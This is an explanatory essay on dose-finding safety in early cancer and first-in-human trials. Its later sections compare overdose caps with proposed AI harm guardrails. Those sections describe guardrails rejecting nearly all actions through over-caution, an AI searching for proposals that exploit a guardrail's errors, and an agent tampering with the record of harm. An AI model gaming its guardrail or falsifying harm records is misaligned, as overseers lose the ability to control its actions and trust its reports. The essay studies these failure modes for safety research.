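The investigators had good reason, under the trial's rules, to move to the sixth dose. None of the first 14 patients had had a dose-limiting toxicity, and the step was the smallest proportional increase in the trial, though it still more than doubled the dose. One patient in the sixth cohort then had a severe cognitive disorder. Another stopped breathing, had two cardiac arrests, and died two days later after a third.

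The Hospitalist reports that the drug's developer, Affimed, put both trials on hold after this death and two life-threatening events in the lymphoma trial, all at the highest doses. Affimed later abandoned the drug. Three leukaemia patients and no lymphoma patients had responded to it.

The published results show how a yes-or-no record can obscure a death. Topp and colleagues list the patient's DLT as a grade 4 respiratory arrest, one grade below fatal. They describe the fatal cardiac arrest in the text, but they attribute two of the four deaths they count during the study to leukaemia and the other two to infections unrelated to the drug.

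The 3+3 rule also made no use of the lymphoma trial, where frequent neurological side effects had led the investigators to give the drug less often. A model could have included those results, but one based only on the leukaemia trial's DLTs might well have allowed the same step. In the twelve-patient BLRM example, a 25 percent cap allowed the dose to double once six patients had taken the current dose without a DLT, and in the leukaemia trial five had. *Precision Dose-Finding Design for Phase I Oncology Trials by Integrating Pharmacology Data* includes a speed-up rule that raises the dose whenever no patient at any level has had a DLT. With AFM11, that rule would have raised the dose to the sixth level.

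### Could anyone have predicted the death?

David Norris, a consultant who argues for adjusting doses to individual patients, reanalysed the leukaemia trial in *Retrospective analysis of a fatal dose-finding trial* (2020). He fitted a Bayesian model to the first five cohorts, using the grades of patients' side effects instead of only counting DLTs. The estimated risk of death at the sixth cohort's starting dose was above 16 percent.

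The model assumes that each patient has a threshold dose for each grade of side effect. The thresholds differ from patient to patient, but the ratio between the thresholds for successive grades is the same for everyone. If that ratio is 2 and a patient's threshold for grade 3 is 1 μg/kg, that patient will have a grade 4 side effect at 2 μg/kg and die at 4 μg/kg. Milder side effects at low doses therefore provide information about the lethal dose.

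A count of DLTs doesn't measure how far a patient's fatal dose lies above the dose that causes a DLT. In a simple version of this model, patients' DLT thresholds follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Each patient's fatal dose lies one standard deviation of that curve above their DLT threshold if the safety margin is narrow, and two if it is wide.

| Patients with a DLT at a given dose | Patients who die, narrow margin | Patients who die, wide margin |
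|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% | 0.05% |
| 25% | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 16% | 2.3% |

Two drugs can have identical DLT rates at every dose while one kills about ten times as many patients at the dose that produces the target DLT rate. An overdose cap based on DLTs would permit the same doses of both.

In *What Were They Thinking?*, Norris uses this model to calculate the expected number of deaths in 3+3 trials. He finds that the chance of a death stays below 10 percent in trials with four to six dose levels if the dose steps are larger than the variation between patients but smaller than the gap between grades. Steps that are too large can take a patient from a moderate side effect to a fatal one, and steps that are too small make it hard to tell a more toxic dose from an unlucky group of patients. If the margin is narrow, no step size meets both conditions.

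The 16 percent figure for AFM11 is much less certain than it looks. The investigators attributed no death in the first five cohorts to the drug, so the estimate depends on the assumed ratio between grades. But respiratory failure caused by a drug's effect on the brain may not belong on the same severity scale as a fever. Norris also coded one side effect in the fifth cohort as grade 3, where Topp and colleagues count no dose-limiting toxicity, and with so few patients a single severe event changes the estimate a lot.

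Norris also knew how the trial had ended. To judge whether the model would be useful, someone would have to run it on many trials, including those in which nobody died, and see how often it gave a false alarm. If it predicted a 16 percent risk of death before every successful dose increase, investigators would rightly ignore it. Norris has a commercial interest too. His consultancy specialises in individualised dosing, and he jokes in *What Were They Thinking?* that the article "surreptitiously" advances the consultancy's methods.

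Even so, the analysis shows that the trial had collected relevant information that the 3+3 rule didn't use. Investigators could have looked at the side-effect grades from the first five cohorts without accepting the 16 percent estimate.

### Adjusting the dose for each patient

Norris argues more broadly that no single dose is right for everyone. A patient who clears the drug slowly might have a DLT at half the dose the cap allows. The ABR-217620 trial had a similar problem with its kidney cancer patients as a group.

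In *Dose Titration Algorithm Tuning (DTAT) should supersede ‘the’ Maximum Tolerated Dose (MTD)*, Norris (2017) proposes that early trials look for a good rule for adjusting doses instead of a single good dose. He simulated 25 patients taking a chemotherapy drug similar to docetaxel, which lowers the number of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. Everyone started at 50 mg. After each three-week cycle, the rule adjusted the patient's dose according to how far the neutrophil count had fallen, aiming for a low point of 500 cells per cubic millimetre. The highest dose that suited a patient was about 30 times the lowest.

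The rule sometimes raised the dose too far. Norris would have investigators correct such faults during the trial, for example by making the increases smaller. He says any real version would need firm upper limits on the dose and on each increase.

Statisticians who reviewed the proposal liked the idea of individual doses but doubted it was ready to use. One objected that Norris had not set out a design a trial could follow. Another pointed out that the method needs a side effect doctors can measure reliably soon after each dose, and that the patient must reach the right dose well before the disease becomes fatal.

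Both of the second reviewer's conditions would have been hard to meet with AFM11. Doctors can count neutrophils every few days and adjust the dose to match, but they can't do that with a respiratory arrest. The leukaemia patients' median survival was 53 days, so half of them would have died before the end of a third three-week cycle. AFM11's investigators did raise each patient's dose after the first week, but on a fixed schedule.

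Titration also makes late harm harder to interpret. If a patient's dose rises every cycle and a DLT occurs in the fourth, the cause may be the latest dose or the total received. Norris (2025), in *Dose-Escalation Trial Protocols That Extend Naturally to Admit Titration*, describes protocols that would let investigators introduce titration gradually, but he leaves out side effects that appear after the observation period, which is typically about a month. He also acknowledges that individual dosing has seen little adoption in cancer trials since the late 1990s.

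Most trial statisticians have looked for something in between. Thall and colleagues describe designs that estimate a separate dose for each subgroup while sharing information between subgroups, and others that weigh benefits against risks according to a patient's prognosis. These designs can protect groups the investigators have thought of, but not a patient whose sensitivity nobody can predict.

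### Mechanisms nobody expected

The worst disasters in early trials came from effects the investigators had not considered. Two of them involved healthy volunteers, and neither trial used the CRM or EWOC.

TGN1412 was an antibody designed to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases by activating T cells. On 13 March 2006, at a private research unit in a London hospital, six volunteers received it at intervals of about ten minutes, and two others received a placebo. The dose was one five-hundredth of what monkeys had tolerated. Within about 90 minutes, the six began to have a violent immune reaction. All of them developed multiple organ failure but survived.

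Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, found no error in how the drug was made or given that could explain the reaction. It concluded that the cause was an unpredicted biological effect in humans. Scientists at a government laboratory later found a likely reason why tests in monkeys had not predicted the reaction. In that species, some of the T cells that cause the reaction in people lack the drug's target.

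An overdose cap would probably not have helped. Nobody had taken the drug before, so the probability of an overdose would have come entirely from the prior, which the investigators would have based on the monkey data.

The British government also appointed an expert group under the immunologist Gordon Duff. In its final report, in December 2006, the group recommended that investigators dose the first volunteers one at a time, far enough apart to see a reaction. With even a two-hour delay, one volunteer would probably have been injured instead of six. The group also recommended basing the first dose of such drugs on the smallest amount expected to have any effect in people, not only on the highest dose that animals tolerate. Investigators in the AFM11 lymphoma trial chose the starting dose this way, which protected the first patients but couldn't make the later dose increases safe.

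The second disaster happened in Rennes, France, in January 2016, in a trial of BIA 10-2474, a drug that blocked an enzyme that breaks down the body's own cannabis-like molecules. Investigators had already given the drug to 84 volunteers, in single doses up to 100 mg and repeated daily doses up to 20 mg, without serious harm. Six more volunteers then took 50 mg a day. One fell ill on the evening of the fifth day and later died. Four of the others had neurological problems of varying severity.

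An expert committee set up by the French medicines agency thought the drug had probably acted on something in the brain other than its intended target. The committee also criticised the increase from 20 to 50 mg, because much lower doses already blocked the enzyme almost completely. The higher dose could add risk but hardly any of the intended effect. A rule based only on side effects can't detect this, and after 84 volunteers without serious harm, a model of DLTs would probably have allowed the increase.

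The French social affairs inspectorate faulted the research company for giving the other five volunteers their sixth dose on the morning after the first went to hospital, without finding out how he was or telling them about his illness.

Dosing one person first, often called sentinel dosing, has since become standard in first-in-human trials. Under the European guideline that took effect in 2018, investigators are expected to do this for each new cohort. It can limit the damage from an unknown mechanism because investigators don't need to predict what might go wrong. But it doesn't reduce the risk to the first person, and it protects the others only if the harm appears before the next person is dosed. A 24-hour delay would have protected five of the six volunteers who took TGN1412. In Rennes, where symptoms began on the fifth day, it would have made little difference unless the investigators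 had also stopped all dosing when the first symptoms appeared.

### A tolerated dose can still be too high

A dose can also be too high because it causes milder side effects that persist. Patients often took the older chemotherapy drugs for a short time, but they take many newer cancer drugs every day for months or years. Diarrhoea or fatigue too mild to count as a DLT may be bearable for three weeks but intolerable for a year.

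Thall and colleagues call it "disconnected from reality" to keep patients for months on a dose that causes severe side effects in 20 to 30 percent of them in the first cycle. They also point out that a CRM with a 30 percent target ranks a dose with a 40 percent DLT rate above one with a 1 percent rate. Choosing the higher dose makes sense only if it works better. The trial will recommend a maximum tolerated dose (MTD) even if the drug doesn't work at all.

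Widmer and colleagues cite a 2015 analysis in which 62 percent of the approved drugs had a recommended dose below their MTD. Doctors also sometimes lower the dose after approval. The FDA approved the chemotherapy drug capecitabine in 1998 at 1,250 mg/m² twice a day. In a survey published in 2022, 41 percent of oncologists who used it for breast or digestive cancers regularly started patients on a lower dose. Later that year, the FDA added a starting dose of 1,000 mg/m² to the label for metastatic breast cancer.

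The lung cancer drug sotorasib is the best-known recent case. Its developer, Amgen, chose a dose of 960 mg a day, but critics saw no evidence that higher doses worked better than lower ones. The Cancer Letter's *Oncologists, advocates, FDA call for an end to MTD* reports that when the FDA approved the drug in 2021, it took the unusual step of requiring a randomised trial comparing 960 mg with 240 mg.

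The result was less clear than the critics had expected. Tumours shrank in about 33 percent of patients on 960 mg and 25 percent of those on 240 mg, while the time before the cancer grew again was almost the same. With about 100 patients on each dose, the difference in response could easily have been due to chance. A trial would need roughly 500 patients per dose to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that size. The FDA left the recommended dose at 960 mg.

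In the same year, the FDA started Project Optimus to replace the search for the MTD with a search for the dose that best balances benefit and tolerability. It issued draft guidance in 2023 and a final version in August 2024. The FDA encourages companies to compare several doses in randomised trials before they apply for approval, and to consider milder side effects, drug levels and signs of benefit as well as DLTs. These recommendations aren't legally binding, and the FDA doesn't expect the trials to be large enough to prove that one dose is better.

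Project Optimus has changed what statisticians try to design, but trials still usually start with dose escalation, because investigators have to learn which doses are too dangerous to include in a randomised comparison. The overdose cap helps them find the MTD, which then becomes the upper limit on the doses to compare. Choosing a dose below that limit requires evidence that a model of first-cycle DLTs doesn't contain.

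## How do harm bounds proposed for AI compare with those used in trials?

Researchers have proposed harm bounds for AI systems that work much like an overdose cap, though so far they exist mainly as theorems and small simulations. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) describe a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI agent proposes. It rejects the action if the probability of harm exceeds a limit under any sufficiently plausible hypothesis.

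They explain the idea with a committee of experts whose theories fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if that member is in the minority. Using the highest harm prediction is safe because the correct member's prediction can't exceed it. Real hypotheses are not equally credible, though, and a large enough set will include some that predict disaster from almost anything. The guardrail therefore ignores hypotheses whose posterior weight is below a plausibility cutoff.

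An overdose cap has the same two settings as the worst-case rule. The rule's limit on harm corresponds to the target toxicity rate, and its plausibility cutoff corresponds roughly to the maximum allowed probability of an overdose. But an overdose cap adds up the weights of all the hypotheses under which a dose is too toxic, while the worst-case rule checks each plausible hypothesis separately and vetoes the experiment if the harm is too great under any one of them.

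### Two bounds and their conditions

The first bound, Proposition 3.3, is for independent observations from a fixed source. Write P(τ | data) for the posterior weight of hypothesis τ, and P(harm | x, τ) for the probability that action x causes harm if τ is true. Find the hypothesis τ′ with the largest product P(τ | data) × P(harm | x, τ). Once there are enough data, the true hypothesis τ* satisfies

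P(harm | x, τ*) ≤ P(harm | x, τ′).

The true hypothesis must be on a countable list of distinct hypotheses and have a prior weight above zero. With enough data, it then has more posterior weight than any rival, so a rival can have a larger product of posterior weight and predicted harm only by predicting more harm. The proposition doesn't specify how much data is enough.

Dose-escalation trials don't produce independent observations from a fixed source, because each dose depends on earlier results. The same is true of an agent that learns as it acts. Proposition 4.5 drops this condition. It ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. Here α is the plausibility cutoff, although EWOC papers use the same letter for the overdose cap. If α is less than δ × (prior weight of the truth),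 then with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(harm | x, τ*) ≤ the highest P(harm | x, τ) among the hypotheses kept,

for every action and at every step.

The seven-dose example, in which a can be 0.5, 1 or 2, shows why. Each hypothesis starts with a weight of one third, so its inverse weight is 3. Suppose the most toxic hypothesis, a = 0.5, is true and a patient takes dose 1. There is a 22 percent chance of a DLT, which would lower that hypothesis's inverse weight to 1.23, and a 78 percent chance of no DLT, which would raise it to 3.51, so the average is still 3.

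A gambler who starts a fair game with 3 dollars and can't go into debt has at most a 30 percent chance of ever holding 10. Likewise, the inverse of the true hypothesis's weight has at most a 30 percent chance of ever reaching 10, which happens when the weight falls to 0.1. With a cutoff of 0.1, the theorem therefore guarantees with only about 70 percent confidence that the guardrail will never exclude the true hypothesis.

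### The worst-case rule in the three-hypothesis example

The table gives the highest dose that each of three rules would allow in this example. The worst-case rule has a limit of 30 percent and a cutoff of 0.1.

| Rule | Before any data | After three patients without a DLT at dose 1 | After seven such patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk no higher than 30% | Dose 3 | Dose 4 | Dose 6 |
| 25% overdose cap | Dose 1 | Dose 4 | Dose 4 |
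| Worst plausible risk no higher than 30% | Dose 1 | Dose 1 | Dose 4 |

Under the toxic hypothesis, dose 2 has a risk of 32 percent, so the worst-case rule keeps the trial at dose 1 while that hypothesis counts as plausible. Its weight falls to 11 percent after six patients without a DLT, and to 9 percent after a seventh, when it no longer counts as plausible. The worst remaining hypothesis is then a = 1, under which the risk at dose 4 is exactly at the limit. The trial can therefore jump three levels, from dose 1 to dose 4, as it can under the overdose cap.

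If the toxic hypothesis is true, the probability that seven patients in a row have no DLT is 0.17. The next cohort could then take a dose with a DLT risk of 55 percent. One DLT among three patients at dose 4 wouldn't correct the mistake, because the toxic hypothesis would still have a weight of only 9.8 percent. Two DLTs would raise that weight to 31 percent and send the trial back to dose 1.

Raising the confidence to 95 percent requires more patients. The cutoff must be below 0.05/3, or about 0.017, and fifteen patients would have to take dose 1 without a DLT before anyone could take a higher dose. If the drug is mild (a = 2), only one patient in 400 would have a DLT at dose 1. Even with a cutoff of 0.1, a trial of the mild drug would need seven patients without a DLT at dose 1 and at least eight more at dose 4 before it could reach dose 7, the right dose.

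An overdose cap's guarantee holds only on average over many drugs, but Proposition 4.5 holds for whichever hypothesis is true, provided that hypothesis has enough prior weight for the chosen cutoff.

The worst-case rule also depends on how investigators divide up the hypotheses. Suppose they replace the toxic hypothesis with three near-copies, each with a value of a close to 0.5 and a prior weight of one ninth. After two patients without a DLT, the copies have a combined weight of 24 percent but only about 8 percent each. All three fall below the cutoff, so the rule allows dose 4 after two patients instead of seven. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only about 10 percent confidence when the prior weight is one ninth. An overdose cap would give almost the same result with the three copies as with the original. In most dose-finding models, a can take any positive value,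 so no single value has any prior weight and the theorem doesn't apply directly.

The rule from Proposition 3.3 behaves even more strangely with so little data. After four patients without a DLT at dose 1, it would allow dose 4 but forbid dose 2. At dose 2, the toxic hypothesis has the largest product of weight and risk, and its risk of 32 percent is over the limit. At dose 4, the largest product belongs to a = 1, whose risk of exactly 30 percent is within the limit. The proposition applies only once there are enough data, and the guardrail includes no test for when that is.

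### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in a simulated game with ten levers. Each lever has ten features, which the agent can see are either on or off. A lever's average reward is the number of its active features that appear on a hidden list, and each pull adds random noise. There are 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at first, and each reward is evidence about which one is correct.

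The game ends in an explosion if a single payout exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set at the expected average payout of the best lever. A lever with exactly that average would explode on half of all pulls. They chose this design to imitate a conflict between safety and something a user wants to maximise, such as profit. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls and ends early if the guardrail rejects every lever.

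The experiment compared guardrails based on the two propositions with one that used the average risk and one that used the true risk, which would be unknown in practice. Each result is an average over 10,000 episodes. With a harm cutoff near zero, the guardrail from Proposition 4.5 rejected almost every action, which led to few explosions but also little reward. Raising the cutoff barely helped, because the guardrail still overestimated the risks. The guardrail from Proposition 3.3 was about as cautious.

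With a cutoff near 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At the highest limit, 10 percent, so many episodes ended early that the agent began to lose reward as well. With a cutoff in between, the guardrail did sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse than the one using the average risk.

The theorem guarantees little for the less cautious settings, which use larger cutoffs. Each hidden list has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so 95 percent confidence requires a cutoff below 0.00005, and any cutoff above about 0.001 has no guarantee. In practice the bound held more often than the theorem guarantees. But for actions with a true harm probability of 50 percent, a guardrail with a large cutoff usually underestimated the harm. It did well overall because of its results on less dangerous actions, where a mistake matters less.

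Bengio and colleagues list over-caution first among their open problems. A simple hypothesis can fit any amount of data and still wrongly predict harm from a harmless action. In the twelve-patient BLRM example, a few more good results would probably have lifted such a veto. But if a hypothesis differs from the true one only in predicting harm from one untried action, no amount of data on other actions will reduce its weight relative to the true hypothesis.

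### Scientist AI

Bengio has since made the guardrail part of a larger plan to build an AI that would explain and predict the world without having goals of its own. The nonprofit LawZero is developing this system, called Scientist AI. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares it to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) applies the plan to scientific experiments. The system would assign probabilities to competing theories and propose experiments likely to distinguish between them. A guardrail would screen out dangerous or unethical proposals. People would run or simulate the remaining experiments, and the system would use the results to update the probabilities. Haines, Perevozskaya and Rosenberger's dose-finding design works on the same principle, with an overdose cap as the guardrail.

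The 2025 proposal estimates harm by averaging over all plausible theories. According to the proposal, this lets the guardrail reject an action that only some theories predict is dangerous, but whether it does depends on the limit. If a theory with a weight of 20 percent predicts certain disaster and the others predict no harm, the average risk is 20 percent. The experiment would be allowed under a limit of 30 percent but not under a limit of 1 percent. With a very low limit, averaging is almost as strict as the worst-case rule, at least for theories that predict certain harm.

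Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, define a guardrail that measures added harm. The system withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, log(p / (1 − p)), by a set threshold or more compared with withholding it. A threshold of 0.5, for example, lets the odds rise by up to 65 percent, which could take the probability of harm from 1 to 1.6 percent, or from 30 to 41 percent.

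This guardrail assumes that withholding an answer is safe, and the 2026 paper says that situations where abstaining is risky need a separate analysis. A cancer trial is such a situation, because underdosing also harms patients. Rejecting an experiment can also do harm if the experiment might have led to a cure.

The main theorem in the 2026 paper addresses a different danger, that training might produce a predictor that systematically hides harm. It states that

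probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training error, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a dangerous predictor would have to make many coordinated mistakes. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. For example, they imagine a chatbot that harms 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 messages to each. If each error had a 1 percent chance and all were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence, and neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice.

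The theorem in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) leaves out much of the problem of screening experiments. It covers harms that require many wrong safety judgments or very large errors, but a single dangerous experiment may need only one approval. It also excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data, the kind that led to the overdoses in the prostate trial.

### Letting a mentor explore

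One possible remedy for over-caution is to let someone else act first. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, study an agent that can hand control to a trusted mentor, either a person or another AI. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for a reward as low as −L, a large loss. Under this prior, once the agent has learned to expect good rewards, an unfamiliar plan offers little gain and risks a large loss.

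The mentor takes over whenever the agent's best plan has an expected value of −1 or less. If L is 99 and each plan either keeps earning 1 or leads to a permanent loss, the mentor would take over once even the best plan had a 2 percent chance of that loss. The mentor also takes control at random times so that the agent can learn from the mentor's actions. The chance that such a period starts is 10 percent at step 1,000 and 1 percent at step 1,000,000.

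Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost all times. They also prove that if an event has a simple enough description and has never happened before, a mentor must be the first to trigger it. The theorems are about an idealised agent that no computer could run exactly.

Investigators in a dose-escalation trial have a role similar to the mentor's when they choose the first dose and decide whether to follow the model. But the agent is only as safe as its mentors, and a mentor may have no safe example to offer for a drug nobody has taken or an experiment nobody has run. Ebtekar and Cohen say that an agent can't guarantee safety by itself in a completely general environment, because to be sure of finding the best strategy it would eventually have to try every sequence of actions, including irreversible ones. Azriel and colleagues'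 impossibility result is a milder version of this problem in dose-finding.

### Experiments don't form a ladder

Doses have a natural order of risk, but experiments in different fields may not. A researcher might run a small version first, but the harm may appear only at full scale or come from a mechanism that the small version lacks.

Patients are also similar enough for one patient's result to be evidence about the next, although the kidney cancer patients in the ABR-217620 trial showed the limits of that assumption. But an experiment may be the only one of its kind, in which case all the evidence about it has to come from other experiments through the hypotheses, much as the evidence about dose 4 in the seven-dose example comes entirely from patients at dose 1.

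This makes it especially important that the truth is among the hypotheses. If the true DLT risk in the example is 5 percent at dose 1 and 70 percent at dose 4, no value of a fits both. The worst-case rule would still allow dose 4 after seven patients without a DLT, with a supposed upper limit of 30 percent on its DLT risk. A low cutoff can't help, since it can only keep hypotheses that are already on the list.

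More data may not help either. Bengio and colleagues describe a learner that observes tosses of a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, one biased towards heads and the other equally biased towards tails. If the hypotheses put the probability of heads at 80 and 20 percent, five more heads than tails makes the first 1,024 times as probable as the second. In a long series of fair tosses, the lead keeps changing between heads and tails, so the learner repeatedly switches from near certainty in one false hypothesis to near certainty in the other.

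In a trial, investigators can usually detect such an error. If the true risk were 70 percent, at least two of three patients at dose 4 would have a dose-limiting toxicity 78 percent of the time, and the investigators could then reduce the dose. In an irreversible experiment, the error can't be corrected this way, because the harm that would reveal it is the harm the veto was supposed to prevent.

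### Rare harms need far more evidence

Trials can learn from small groups partly because they tolerate a high risk of harm. If n independent attempts under the same conditions cause no harm, one can be 95 percent confident that the risk per attempt is below p when (1 − p)ⁿ is at most 0.05.

| Risk to rule out | Attempts without harm needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
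| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |

Nine patients without a dose-limiting toxicity are enough to support a limit of 30 percent, a typical target toxicity rate. Supporting even a 1 percent limit would take about ten times as many patients as a typical dose-escalation trial enrols, and few people would accept a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe.

A good theory can reduce the amount of direct evidence required. Engineers don't need to test 299 bridges to learn how much weight one can carry, because they can test the materials and calculate the bridge's strength. Similarly, a guardrail could rule out a harm by relying on well-tested laws of nature instead of counting safe attempts. But confidence in that judgment then depends on whether those laws cover the new experiment, which a harm bound can't establish by itself.

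### Small risks add up

A limit on each action doesn't limit the total risk. In the exploding bandit, even the guardrail that used the true risks had many explosions when the limit was 10 percent. If every pull has a 10 percent chance of an explosion, the chance of at least one in 25 pulls is

1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 93 percent.

Keeping the total risk below 10 percent over 25 equally risky steps would require a limit of about 0.42 percent per step. Without other evidence, it would take 711 harmless attempts to show that the risk was that low. Proposition 4.5 doesn't solve this problem because, although its confidence level covers all steps at once, each step may still carry a risk up to the limit.

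Trials accept that risk accumulates across patients. If 30 patients each have a 25 percent risk of a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT), the investigators expect seven or eight DLTs, and each one mainly affects a single patient. In a series of experiments where one accident could affect everybody, the relevant risk is the total across the series.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) acknowledges that many answers could each pass the guardrail and still be dangerous together. If 20 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.1 and the increases added up, the probability of harm would rise from 1 percent to about 7 percent. The paper suggests dividing a total risk budget between the answers, but that requires showing how the separate risks combine.

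### Proposals can adapt to the veto

An overdose cap changes which doses patients take but not how toxic the drug is. An AI that proposes experiments, however, may learn which descriptions pass the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues ask how to ensure that an agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate.

When an AI searches for proposals that pass a guardrail, the guardrail's errors become more common among those that pass, even if the AI does not intend to exploit them. Suppose the guardrail misses 1 percent of dangerous experiments. If the AI submits 100 dangerous variants and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 63 percent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns of a related effect, in which an optimiser finds "false treasures", plans that look good only because the model is overconfident. Dose-escalation trials offer little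 guidance here, because they choose from a handful of dose levels that the investigators fixed in advance.

An agent might also tamper with the record of harm. A trial can miss harm that comes after the first treatment cycle, but the drug doesn't alter the patient's records. Bengio and colleagues consider two hypotheses, one about whether harm happens and the other about whether it gets recorded. As long as the records are accurate, both fit the data equally well. A low enough cutoff will probably keep both, and if the hypothesis about actual harm counts tampering as harm, the guardrail could veto the agent's first attempt to tamper. A higher cutoff might discard that hypothesis before the agent makes an attempt.

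*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) analyses guardrails for AI agents that use software tools. One standard method, conformal calibration, uses past cases to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. The guarantee holds even with limited data, but sometimes the only way to meet it is to block every action. The method also assumes that the guardrail doesn't affect what the agent proposes. If a veto changes the agent's next proposal, earlier tests run without vetoes may no longer show how often the guardrail will fail.
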